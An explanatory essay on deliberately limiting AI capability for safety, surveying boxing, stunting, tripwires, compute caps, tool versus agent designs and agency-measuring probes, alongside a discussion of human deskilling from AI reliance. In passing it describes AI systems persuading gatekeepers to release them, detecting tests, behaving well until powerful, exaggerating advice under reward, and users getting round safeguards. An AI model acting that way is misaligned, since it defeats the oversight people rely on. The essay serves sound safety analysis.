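# Limiting AI capability for safety, and what reliance on AI does to human skill and knowledge

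## What does it mean to limit an AI system's capability?

Capability limitation means deliberately keeping an AI system, or all AI systems, less capable than developers could make them. A limit can be narrow, as when a company leaves one dangerous subject out of a model's training, or it can cover the whole field, as it would if governments agreed to ban systems more powerful than today's. Supporters mainly hope to avoid a catastrophe from advanced AI. Critics answer that rivals will break the limits, and that limiting AI gives up much of the good it could do.

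AI also changes the people who rely on it. Someone who hands mental work to AI may lose the ability to do it unaided, a beginner may never learn to, and both then have less to teach others. How much this happens depends partly on how capable people let AI systems become.

### Aims, access and ability

Suppose a company has trained a language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to produce its own, and the model has learned enough biology to help someone design a pathogen. The company can make the model safer in three different ways.

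The company can work on alignment, which means shaping what the system aims at. It trains the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and, if the training goes well, to have no aims that would lead it towards harm. The model keeps its knowledge of biology, so safety depends on the training having produced the right disposition, and on nobody finding a prompt or a small amount of retraining that bypasses it.

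An access limit restricts who may use an ability or which tools the model has. The company could reserve the full model for vetted laboratories, filter the public's questions, or deny the model any connection to services that synthesise DNA. The model again keeps the ability, so a thief who copies its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves) also gets its knowledge of biology.

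Limiting an AI system's capability means preventing it from having a particular ability. A developer might remove hazardous virology from the training text, or train a weaker model. Clever prompts can then elicit little of that ability. A determined group could still train the missing knowledge back in, and a vaccine researcher who wanted it for good reasons can't get it from the model.

Real safeguards mix limits on what a model can do, what it aims to do, and who can use it, and the boundaries between these are not sharp. A rough test is to imagine someone with bad intentions and a full copy of the weights. If that person can use the model's dangerous ability, or recover it with a little work, the safeguard worked through the model's aims or through access to it, not by limiting its capability.

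Limits can also apply over time and across developers. Capability restraint means slowing or halting the development of more capable systems. One method is a compute cap, a legal or agreed limit on how much computation developers may use to train or run a model. The rationale is that more computation has so far fairly reliably made models more capable.

### What the limits should prevent

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting human disempowerment or extinction. Some writers define it more narrowly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, reserves "catastrophic" for harms that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but from which humanity can recover, and uses "existential" for harms from which it never can. The difference matters when people choose between preventing a disaster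 and learning from it, since no one could learn from an existential disaster. The broader definition is enough for most arguments about capability limits, which usually concern both kinds of harm.

Such harm can happen in two main ways. One is misuse, in which someone uses AI to do harm deliberately. The other is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Grey and Segerie trace this second danger to misalignment, where a system pursues goals that conflict with what its makers wanted, even if the makers meant well. The pathogen model is dangerous in both ways, but the remedies differ. Making a model obedient does not by itself prevent misuse, because an obedient model would also do what a bioterrorist asks. Removing the ability helps whether a malicious user or the model itself would have used it.

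Grey and Segerie add systemic risks, which arise from how AI is integrated into society and can occur without malicious people or misbehaving AI. These include enfeeblement, in which people increasingly depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also worries about enfeeblement.

How much damage a system could do also depends on how it operates. Tool AI answers a question or performs a bounded task when someone asks, and does not pursue goals on its own. An agent plans and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. For example, a tool might explain how a protein binds to a cell, while an agent given the goal of making a virus spread faster might search the literature, run design software, compare the candidates and order materials. The same model can often serve as either, depending on the software around it. Keeping AI a tool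 may therefore mean an access limit, such as withholding that software and the connections, or a capability limit, such as building a model that plans badly.

By July 2026, AI models had outscored PhD-level experts on some benchmarks, or standard tests, of the biology and chemistry relevant to misuse. However, a high score does not prove that a novice with the model could make a working pathogen in a laboratory. Users could consistently get round the safeguards on models in circulation. In some critical software, new models had raised the number of real vulnerabilities found to more than eleven times the earlier count. Models whose weights anyone can download trailed the best closed models by an estimated 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. The use of agents rose sharply in 2025 and kept rising in early 2026. Developers were also using AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests,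 but some models could detect when they were being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

### Skills in the hands of machines

Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid to reduce the mental work a task requires. Examples include writing a shopping list and letting a phone pick the route to a friend's house. Offloading is normal. People have used paper to store what they would otherwise have to remember for thousands of years, and the effort they save can go to something else.

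Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. A driver who knew the city well twenty years ago, but has followed his phone's directions ever since, may find when the battery dies that he has forgotten parts of the city's layout. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. The driver's daughter, who has used a phone for directions since her first driving lesson, never learned the layout. Her father can perhaps relearn it with a few weeks of practice, but she would have to start from nothing, and she may not notice that she lacks the skill because the phone gets her everywhere on time.

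Some skills are also hard to store because they depend on tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that nobody can fully write down and that people learn by working with someone who has it. A recipe gives the weight of flour and water, but a baker judges by touch when the dough has been kneaded enough, and an apprentice learns to do this by working beside the baker and making mistakes. If machines knead all the dough for a generation, people may lose that skill even though they still have the recipe.

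Many skills can be lost with little harm to society. Few drivers can shoe a horse, for example. Losing a skill matters if the machine that replaces it may one day be unavailable, or if someone needs the skill to check whether the machine is working properly.

### From *Erewhon* to superintelligence

The ideas of deliberately limiting machines and of gradually coming to depend on them are both older than the computer. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed an article called "Darwin among the Machines", signed "Cellarius". Its author was Samuel Butler, who later recalled it as the first part he wrote of *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about an imaginary country. The novel's narrator discovers that the inhabitants wrecked their own machinery some five hundred years before his visit, prompted by a treatise called the "Book of the Machines". The treatise begins by remarking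 that an observer of the early earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust, would have denied that consciousness could ever come out of it, so nobody should be confident that no new kind of mind will come out of machines. It also warns of human dependence on them.

Butler then describes in the novel an extreme case of capability limitation. A civil war between machinists and anti-machinists reportedly kills half the population. The victorious anti-machinists smash the more complicated machines and burn the engineers' workshops and every treatise on mechanics. Yet they won the war while using every known improvement in weaponry, and new weapons appeared during the fighting. The knowledge is not entirely lost. Some three centuries later, antiquaries collect fragments of the old machines and work out what they were for, with no intention of using them.

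*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) portrays an extreme form of the other idea, dependence. People live alone in underground rooms where a worldwide Machine supplies air, food, music and each other's voices, and they look up which button to press in a Book. The "master brains" who understood the system are long dead. They left full directions, and each of their successors has mastered a portion, but nobody alive understands the whole. People serve the Machine with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence".

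Forster's people complain when the music develops a fault, then get used to it, and the same happens with the stinking bath water. Eventually the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, needs repair itself. The authorities belatedly ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to study how the central power station works, but the station is in France. The respirators that once let people visit the surface have been gone for years. The people in *Erewhon* destroyed their machines while they could still live without them, though doing so caused dreadful harm, and Forster's people no longer have that choice. Neither story is evidence, but together they illustrate the problem clearly.

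The philosopher Nick Bostrom shaped much of the modern vocabulary for limiting AI. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about machines far cleverer than people. He treats their safety as a strange version of the familiar problem faced by a buyer who hires someone to view houses and negotiate prices, when that person has different interests and knows things the buyer does not. Bostrom divides the remedies into capability control and motivation selection. *Capability control method*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, describes the first as restricting what an AI can do and the second as restricting what it wants to do.

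John Danaher describes four methods of motivation selection in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014). Engineers might write rules directly into the system, though a machine ordered never to let humans come to harm could put everyone in an artificial coma to keep them safe. They might give it a procedure for working out its own moral standards, though they could choose the wrong procedure. They might start from a mind with decent motives, probably a human one, and amplify its intelligence. Or they might "domesticate" the system by giving it modest aims in a confined setting. The usual example is an oracle, whose only goal is to answer questions correctly. An oracle looks like tool AI, but Bostrom classes it as motivation selection because its safety comes from its goal, not from any inability. Danaher points out that even this goal could give an oracle a reason to acquire vast resources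 to check its answers.

Capability control also has four methods, which Danaher describes in a companion piece published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Only some of them limit capability in the sense used above. *Boxing* cuts the system off from the world, physically or by restricting the information that passes in and out. This is close to an access limit, and it is only as strong as the human gatekeepers, whom a clever system might persuade to let it out. *Incentive methods* leave the system's abilities unchanged but give it reasons to cooperate. Bostrom imagines an AI that values nothing except certain strings of numbers, each worth 99 per cent of the satisfaction still available. If cheating carries at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next string, and cooperating less than 1 per cent, the AI should cooperate, because all the later strings together are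 worth only a hundredth of what remains.

*Stunting* lowers a system's ability through slow hardware, little memory or restricted data. Bostrom argues that a system stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, while one stunted too little overcomes the handicap. Narrow data may not help either, because an intelligent enough system might infer a good deal about other things from it. The IEET piece gives the example of an AI that can process only facts about peptide chemistry. *Tripwires* shut a project down if detectors catch an escape attempt, monitoring finds suspicious changes in the system's internal processing, or tests show its abilities nearing a threshold. A tripwire on ability is a form of capability restraint, as long as developers don't become impatient and switch it off.

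Bostrom's doubts about stunting concern superintelligence, and they carry less weight for a system that cannot work out virology from scraps of information. Another doubt applies at any level of ability. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes from December 2014, likens capability control to slowing down AI research, because it gains time but may let somebody less careful overtake the controlled system with an uncontrolled one. The notes add that this could be too pessimistic, since a constrained AI might help people reach a more stable position.

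All these controls need competent people to judge what a system can do, notice when something is wrong, and get the work done after switching it off. Limits on AI may help preserve human skill, because people go on practising, and have to teach, whatever AI cannot do. Loss of skill may also make limits impracticable, because people who can no longer work without AI may be unable to cope with limits on it or tell whether those limits are working. Neither effect is guaranteed. Removing a model's ability to design pathogens does not help people keep their sense of direction, and a government with enough experts left might restrain AI competently even if most of its citizens had forgotten how to manage without it.

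## Why might less capable AI be safer?

The usual case for limiting what AI can do has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The more an AI system can do, the more harm it could do.
2. People can learn to make more capable systems safe, but this takes time and work.
3. If AI's abilities outrun people's means of making it safe, a catastrophe becomes likely.
4. Developers should therefore keep AI's abilities within what people can make safe.

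Under this argument, developers may build a stronger system once they know how to make it safe, so the limit can rise over time.

### The safety range

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes only for himself, presents a simple model of much the same reasoning. Every developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built or used so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or use safely. The developer has to keep its frontier within its safety range. "Powerful" covers both a system's abilities and the tools and permissions people give it, so limiting access can sometimes keep the frontier within that range as well as limiting capability can.

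Carlsmith names three "security factors". Safety progress extends the range of capabilities that can be developed safely, for example through better ways of shaping what AI systems aim at or stronger defences against systems that misbehave. Risk evaluation means working out where the frontier and the edge of that range lie, and where the next step would put them. Capability restraint means holding development back, or redirecting it, when that step would be unsafe. He compares the three to what an explorer needs in a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched: a heat lamp to melt the slime harmlessly, a torch to see it, and the ability to stand still until the lamp has melted it.

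In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that AI safety research is not much use if developers can't stop when it reveals a danger. They oppose any country racing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. They note that much safety research consists of risk evaluation, such as testing for dangerous abilities, auditing for hidden aims and forecasting future developments. Suppose a test shows that a company's next model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. If the company feels it must release the model anyway because a rival is about to release something similar, it creates the danger despite knowing about it. The warning might still give hospitals time to prepare, but that is a small benefit. Other safety methods have the same weakness. For example,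 monitoring that catches a system acting maliciously achieves little if nobody can then withdraw the system.

Carlsmith acknowledges that his model leaves out a lot. Safety comes in degrees, abilities don't lie along a single line, and a careful developer may coexist with a reckless one. The model also doesn't show how far the safety range extends. Someone who thinks AI is easy to make safe would put the upper limit far above the capabilities of any AI now expected.

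### Does more ability mean more harm?

Weak AI systems can do a lot of harm because they are weak. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, which would have harmed fewer patients if it had been more capable. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the sepsis.

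So the first premise is false if it refers to the harm a system typically does, but much more plausible if it refers to the worst harm a system could do. The worst case is what matters here, because the case for limits is about catastrophe. The sepsis tool was bad at its job, but nobody could have used it to design a virus, and it could not have taken over anything.

A system too weak to cause a catastrophe itself may help people build one that can. A limit that considered only direct harm would allow a model that knows no virology and is very bad at hacking, but is excellent at finding better ways to train AI. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's concern that misuse of models like this could lead to "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models".

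This changes how people should measure danger, but abilities can still be dangerous. Skill at AI research has to count as a dangerous ability even when a system's other skills are modest. Carlsmith notes that his model extends to many kinds of ability at once, and that the aim is then to avoid the dangerous combinations. But many people hope that skill at AI research will speed up safety research, so leaving it out would mean giving up that possible benefit.

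More capable AI can also prevent harm. Google has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software, which helps it find security flaws more effectively. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if developers made their models useless for finding flaws, defenders would lose this help while determined attackers trained their own models. This is a good argument about software, where the person who finds a flaw can often fix it, but a weaker one about biology, because knowing how a new virus would spread does not by itself protect anyone from it. The balance between attack and defence differs between fields, which is a reason not to treat every increase in capability as equally dangerous.

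### Does waiting make AI safer?

One objection to the second premise, that safety improves with time and work, is that safety research depends on progress in AI, so slowing AI down would slow the research too. Findings about weak systems may not hold for strong ones, and strong ones could do some of the research themselves. OpenAI once planned to build an AI alignment researcher about as good as a human and use it to align more powerful systems.

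Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that slower development gives researchers more time with each generation of systems. Suppose 100 researchers study each generation until the next one replaces it. If that takes two years, they put 200 researcher-years into each generation. If a race cuts it to one year, they see the same systems in the same order but put in only 100 researcher-years before each step up in capability. A race also tempts companies to move people and AI from safety research to making systems more powerful.

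Doubling the time for safety research may not double the results, and extra time helps little if the crucial experiment requires a system that does not yet exist. That is a problem for a permanent freeze, but slower development would still reach the stronger systems. As Carlsmith points out in a later essay, the amount of time available still matters even if AI systems do most of the alignment work.

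Even perfect alignment would not prevent misuse, stop a country from attacking a rival that seemed about to build AGI, or keep people from gradually handing decisions to AI because their competitors had done so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count all of these as possible routes to catastrophe and argue that dealing with them takes legislation, negotiation and public debate, none of which anyone can speed up at will. An AI system might draft a good treaty quickly, but governments would still have to trust each other enough to sign it.

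### Does the danger lie in the model or in its use?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but they reject the conclusion that developers should limit them. They distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. In their account, people lose control when a capable system first gains power and then uses it against them. Writers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can stop AI from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would stop AI from gaining power by controlling what people let it do. They therefore think risk comes mainly from deploying AI and much less from developing it.

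A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used for advertising or fraud. A developer could hardly remove the model's ability to write fraudulent emails without also removing its ability to write advertisements. The better defences are spam filters, browser warnings and staff who can recognise fraudulent emails. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on screening when people obtain what they need to make them.

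They expect ordinary caution to deal with most misaligned systems too. A robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important.

Their general policy is resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it through early warning systems, accident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They contrast it with "nonproliferation", or keeping powerful AI in few hands. In nonproliferation they include licences, export controls and also making a model "forget" dangerous knowledge, which is a capability limit. They think nonproliferation is unenforceable because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. They also think it is fragile because, if most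 products depend on the same few models, a single flaw affects them all, much as computer worms spread through machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

The fragility objection is strong against rules about who may build powerful AI, but weaker against a limit that applies to every developer, which need not reduce the number of suppliers. The emphasis on deployment also leaves a gap, because a system could do harm during training or testing, or a thief could copy it, before anyone has decided to deploy it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that AI companies could not stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models. After a theft, society would have to rely on its other defences.

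The paperclip robot is also an easy case because it misbehaves openly. A system that behaved well until it had gained enough power would pass its early trials. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an engineering problem, and they are right that developers have an advantage because they can examine a system's internal workings. They will need that advantage, since some models can detect when they are being tested.

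Resilience works best when a society survives its first serious failure and can learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. This uncertainty justifies doing the research, but not assuming its result in the meantime. They concede that some measures they favour, such as releasing open models, might make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advise governments to pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult with open models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

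### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2025), accept that AI threatens humanity's existence and argue that efforts to make it safe could make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her get higher before she falls, so an onlooker who cares about her should refuse.

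They think AI safety measures may work like the chalk. Their argument assumes that AI will eventually fail badly, which they define as directly causing at least 10,000 deaths. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be, and safety measures postpone that failure until AI is more powerful. On this argument, people shouldn't take the measures, because they shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. The argument doesn't apply to all safety measures, because sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

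Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety could improve enough to prevent the fall altogether. They argue that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Safety also becomes steeply harder to improve as it nears perfection, because it requires more and more precision, while doing damage requires none. Using AI to strengthen the safeguards would not be enough, because even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance.

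Suppose that without safety measures AI would certainly fail early and kill 10,000 people, and that with them the only possible failure would kill all eight billion. If expected deaths are all that count, the measures are worthwhile only if they bring the chance of that failure below one in 800,000.

But the calculation leaves out what happens after the early failure. A climber who falls has to start again from the ground, whereas AI developers who have an accident keep their chips, code and knowledge, and can carry on from roughly where they were. Without safety measures, the world might therefore suffer the small disaster and then the large one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if refusing the chalk is right for one climb, it is right for every climb, but that is true only if each climb starts from the bottom. Refusing safety measures keeps AI weak only if accidents persuade people to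 stop, or at least set them back a long way.

Unlike chalk, which helps a climber go higher, a capability limit keeps her near the ground. A reader who commented on Cappelen and colleagues' abstract in an online forum made a similar objection, that the main safety measure people were arguing for was to pause or halt AI development. The paper itself allows that its reasoning might support a ban on some AI research. Its argument therefore counts far more against safety work that leaves AI development unrestricted than against restrictions. It also counts against a temporary pause in which researchers improve the safeguards before everyone resumes, because the improved safeguards would then help developers build more capable systems.

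### Never, later, or ready to stop

People who accept the case for limits often conflate three conclusions: that nobody should ever build superhuman AI, that people should build it later, and that they should build the ability to stop.

The premises at the start of this section are not enough to justify a permanent ban. If people can learn to make stronger systems safe, the safety range might one day include superhuman ones. A supporter of the ban has to show that this will never happen, or that attempting it is too dangerous. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's doubts about near-perfect safety would support that case, if correct. Carlsmith classes the sort of outcome a permanent ban would produce as "costly non-failure", in which people keep control of AI but give up some of the main benefits of superintelligence.

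Delay makes sense if it leads to safer systems and the gain in safety is worth the benefits people forgo while they wait. A high risk alone does not justify delay, because waiting is pointless if the risk is not falling. Carlsmith thinks a well-coordinated world would probably hold back superintelligence for some years while learning how to make it safe. He thinks a pause of a few years may be feasible in the actual world, but is much more doubtful about one lasting decades.

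Supporters of delay also disagree about how to use the time. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety organisation, favour a global pause followed by work on enhancing human intelligence, because they think people should not attempt alignment at their present level of ability. He would rather spend the time on alignment research with real AI systems, much of it done by AI. A ban on all AI development would prevent that, so he prefers rules that require developers to meet a safety standard at each new level of capability before going further.

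The ability to stop, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes", is the easiest of the three to defend. Someone who doubts that AI is near the edge of the safety range can still want brakes in case it gets there, and a government can prepare them without slowing anything down today. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to be ready to change course also supports preparing brakes, though they would reject many of the means. A body powerful enough to halt AI development worldwide could abuse that power, which is one of Carlsmith's main worries. Brakes also take time to build, so a government that starts writing the law and hiring inspectors after a test has found something alarming may not finish before the developer releases the model.

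## Which abilities could be left out while AI stays useful?

A pause holds back every ability, including the harmless ones. Several researchers would rather leave out whatever makes an AI system dangerous and keep the rest. The system's usefulness then depends on the job. Finding a new drug is a good test because people badly want AI's help with it and it involves dangerous knowledge.

Suppose a team wants an antibiotic for a bacterium that resists the existing ones. The compound must kill the bacterium, spare human cells and be practical to make. Chemists propose compounds, predict which look promising, make and test a few, and use the results to choose the next batch. A highly capable agent with a budget and a robotic laboratory could run this whole loop by itself. Each of the proposed designs leaves out some of that agent's abilities.

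### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing mental work well). People have all three, so a system that matched the best humans on all three could replace people completely. Aguirre would prohibit that combination and allow systems that are high in only one or two.

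*Engineering the future*, the chapter of *Keep the Future Human* on what to build instead, describes AI systems that don't combine autonomy, generality and high capability. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, is very capable but narrow. Systems with two of these properties are more useful and riskier, and the chapter says they need careful management. It compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can hurt people but is not dangerous in the way a pet tiger is.

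The antibiotic team could use a narrow model that predicts very accurately which molecules kill bacteria, a general assistant that reads the literature and suggests experiments but can't start any, and a robot that runs the same test all night unattended. Aguirre also allows systems that combine such parts, as long as people can follow and control what the whole system does. If a part acts on its own, he wants a guarantee, meaning a numerical estimate of the chance of failure and a reason to believe it. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Such proofs are currently feasible only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

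This design is weakest where its parts are combined, because the combined system is already general and highly capable. It lacks only autonomy, the easiest of the three to add. A chemist who is tired of clicking "approve" may be able to switch the system from showing people the best action to carrying it out, just as easily as its programmers can. In a passage quoted in Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Holden Karnofsky, who apparently introduced the idea of tool AI, found it reassuring that programmers can choose between the two.

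Aguirre would make developers who combined all three properties legally liable for any harm their systems did, even if they had been careful. Makers of more limited systems would get some protection from liability. He would also cap computation.

### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), would keep nearly all the abilities but spread them across a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, rather than put them into one system with an open-ended goal. He calls this "comprehensive AI services". One service might translate documents and another design circuits, while others develop new services when people ask for them. Together they could do anything a general agent could. A good translation system may have to know a lot of chemistry and history, but its task is still to turn one text into another and then stop.

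Drexler describes how this would work for engineering design, and the same approach applies to drugs. One service would discuss the antibiotic with the chemists. Another would turn the discussion into a precise specification, including, for example, the dose at which the compound must work and the dose at which it must still be harmless. Other services would repeatedly generate molecules, simulate them and score them against the specification. People would decide which compounds to make and, much later, whether to try them on patients.

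People often worry that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler's arrangement leaves that broad goal with people and institutions instead of giving it to any single system. The law already requires human oversight of the riskiest steps in biomedical research.

A service that only gives advice could still manipulate the people it advises. Suppose a compound has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a drug if a team tests it. The team would have a 50 per cent chance of testing it after an honest report and a 90 per cent chance after a glowing one. If developers train the adviser to produce as many drugs as possible, the honest report scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the glowing one 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the training rewards exaggeration. Drexler would instead score advice by what happens if people follow it. Both reports then score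 0.1, and exaggeration gains nothing. He warns that competition could bring the problem back if customers prefer the most appealing adviser.

Drexler also concedes that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and that people could deliberately use them to build a dangerous agent. Someone with bad intentions and a copy of all the services would have every ability they needed. Drexler's design therefore does little to limit what AI as a whole can do. It mainly weakens the reason for building an all-purpose agent, since people could get the same work done without one.

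### An AI that only estimates probabilities

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, the means to act, and goal-directedness. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would keep the intelligence, have very few means to act, and pursue no goals. It would explain data and estimate probabilities.

It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and weighs them by Bayes' rule:

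P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

A theory is more credible if it was plausible to begin with and if it made the observed data likely. An inference machine answers questions by averaging over the theories, giving more weight to the more credible ones.

Suppose a compound kills the bacterium, and two theories of how are equally plausible. It may damage the cell wall, or it may block an enzyme. The team finds that a mutant with an altered enzyme survives. That result had an 80 per cent chance if the enzyme theory is right and a 20 per cent chance if the wall theory is right, so the enzyme theory is now 80 per cent likely. If a related compound has a 90 per cent chance of working under the enzyme theory and a 10 per cent chance under the wall theory, its overall chance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 per cent. The same estimates can help choose the next experiment, because the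 most informative test is often one where the two theories predict different results. Bengio and colleagues argue that scientific discovery can work this way without an agent.

They expect such a system to be safe for several reasons. Each question has one correct probability, given the data and the starting assumptions, so a perfectly trained system could not steer people by choosing among answers. It would also distinguish what people write from what is true, so it would treat a company's statement that its compound is harmless as data to explain. And users could ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system has no influence. Otherwise, a forecast that a compound will fail might come true because it led the team to abandon the compound.

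A real problem involves far too many theories to check one by one, so a neural network would have to approximate the answers. Bengio and colleagues claim that more computation would bring it closer to the correct probabilities. However, they compare the search for good theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where a mountain may remain undiscovered unless the searcher visits every spot. For the antibiotic team, the system could miss the theory that explains why a promising compound destroys the liver. Bengio and colleagues would give the system every theory that scientists have already proposed, which would help with known dangers but not with one that nobody has thought of.

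Their nearer-term plan is a "guardrail" that estimates the chance that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if that chance is too high. They would make it by retraining an existing model, so they expect weaker assurances than from a system trained from scratch. This may be the most practical part of the proposal, but it still involves an agent, whose safety depends on the guardrail recognising harm. A lack of goals also doesn't prevent misuse, since an honest system could still help someone make bacteria more dangerous.

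### Several bounds, and a ceiling on agency

Developers can weaken an agent in several ways instead of removing a single property. Bengio and colleagues mention, for example, narrowing its knowledge, restricting its actions and shortening the period over which it can plan. Bounded AI combines limits like these. The aim is a system that is good enough at some things to be useful but too weak at others to cause a catastrophe, and that people can interrupt before any damage spreads.

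The antibiotic team might use a system that is excellent at chemistry but has learned nothing about politics or persuasion. It could be limited to planning one batch of experiments at a time, with no internet connection and a person starting each batch. With several limits, a mistake about one of them need not be disastrous. If the system planned further ahead than its developers thought, it would still be bad at persuading people to help it.

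Setting the limits is difficult because it requires understanding a field well enough to tell which combinations of abilities are dangerous. This is hard in medicine, where the knowledge needed to cure people overlaps with the knowledge needed to harm them. Developers also need a way to keep unwanted knowledge out of the AI, perhaps by filtering its training data.

A law could limit agency directly if regulators had a way to measure it. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring it separately from intelligence, on three scales. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system sticks to its preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking people. Goal persistence is the extent to which it keeps pursuing a goal after failed attempts.

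They would train simple classifiers, or "probes", to read these traits from the numbers inside a running language model. To adjust persistence, for example, software can replace h, the numbers at some stage of the computation, with h + αv, where v is the direction in which those numbers change as persistence rises. A positive α makes the model more persistent and a negative one less so, and a controller adjusts α until the probe's reading reaches the chosen level. Regulators could then require tests, set stricter limits in sensitive fields, let insurers charge more for systems with high readings, and ban any system above an absolute ceiling.

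Boddy and Joseph suggest that a research assistant might have high independence but low rigidity, so that it still responds to guidance. The antibiotic team would probably also want it to be persistent, since most compounds fail. That complicates the regulator's job, because persistence makes an agent more useful but also harder to stop.

Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that their approach needs empirical validation. Tests would need to check whether the readings track agency itself or something that tends to accompany it. Even accurate readings would miss agency that comes from outside the model. For example, a short program that calls the model again after every failed batch would make the whole system persistent, even if the model's own reading stayed low. Anyone with a copy of the weights could also run the model without the controls.

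### Will people turn tools into agents?

Gwern Branwen thinks that attempts to keep AI as a tool are unstable, because agents are worth more and learn better.

The economic argument is that people slow machines down. Suppose each round of the antibiotic search takes ten days, nine for the machines and one for a chemist to decide what to do next. However fast the machines become, the search can never go more than ten times faster while the chemist still needs that day. The better the machines get, the more a rival gains by leaving the chemist out. People may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Gwern writes that by around 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting human errors, even slips of the mouse. People also usually want a result rather than advice, as when a driver using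 a map app would rather get to the destination without having to drive.

Gwern's other argument is that a system may need much less data if it can choose the data itself. Suppose the lowest dose that kills the bacterium is between 1 and 1,000 units. A system that learns from doses someone else picked at random may need roughly a thousand results to find it to the nearest unit. A system that picks its own doses can try 500, then 250 or 750, and keep halving the range, which takes about ten tests. AlphaGo reached about professional level by learning to predict moves from human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act, so given enough data it should do at least as well as a tool at any task.

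A tool might even recommend the change itself. The online post *Tools want to become agents* points out that if someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the plan should make good use of every available resource, including the tool itself. The best plan may therefore be to let the tool act.

The economic argument is weaker for antibiotics than for chess. Bacteria take time to grow, and trials in patients take years, with or without an agent. If each batch takes two weeks to make and test, removing a chemist who needs an hour to approve the next one saves little time. Drexler makes a similar distinction between decisions. The need for speed is a reason to let AI make quick tactical choices, such as stock trades. For slower strategic choices, an AI system that could decide well could also give people a list of good options, and they would lose little by choosing from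 it themselves.

The argument about learning is strong, but its conclusion is less worrying than it may seem, because Gwern counts many things as actions, including a neural network's choice of which part of an image to examine more closely. Halving a range of doses is also an action in this sense, and a very simple, harmless program can do it. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid systems that pursue goals in the outside world, and they would use probability estimates to choose experiments instead. A ban on agents could therefore keep some of the benefits of choosing data well. The loss would be greater where a system has to learn by carrying out long projects and seeing how they turn out.

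Events since 2025 support Gwern's prediction about demand. Aguirre noted in March 2025 that companies had informally called it the "year of the agent", and agents did spread quickly. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives user demand as the reason. But companies were free to build agents, so their choices don't show whether a limit would have worked.

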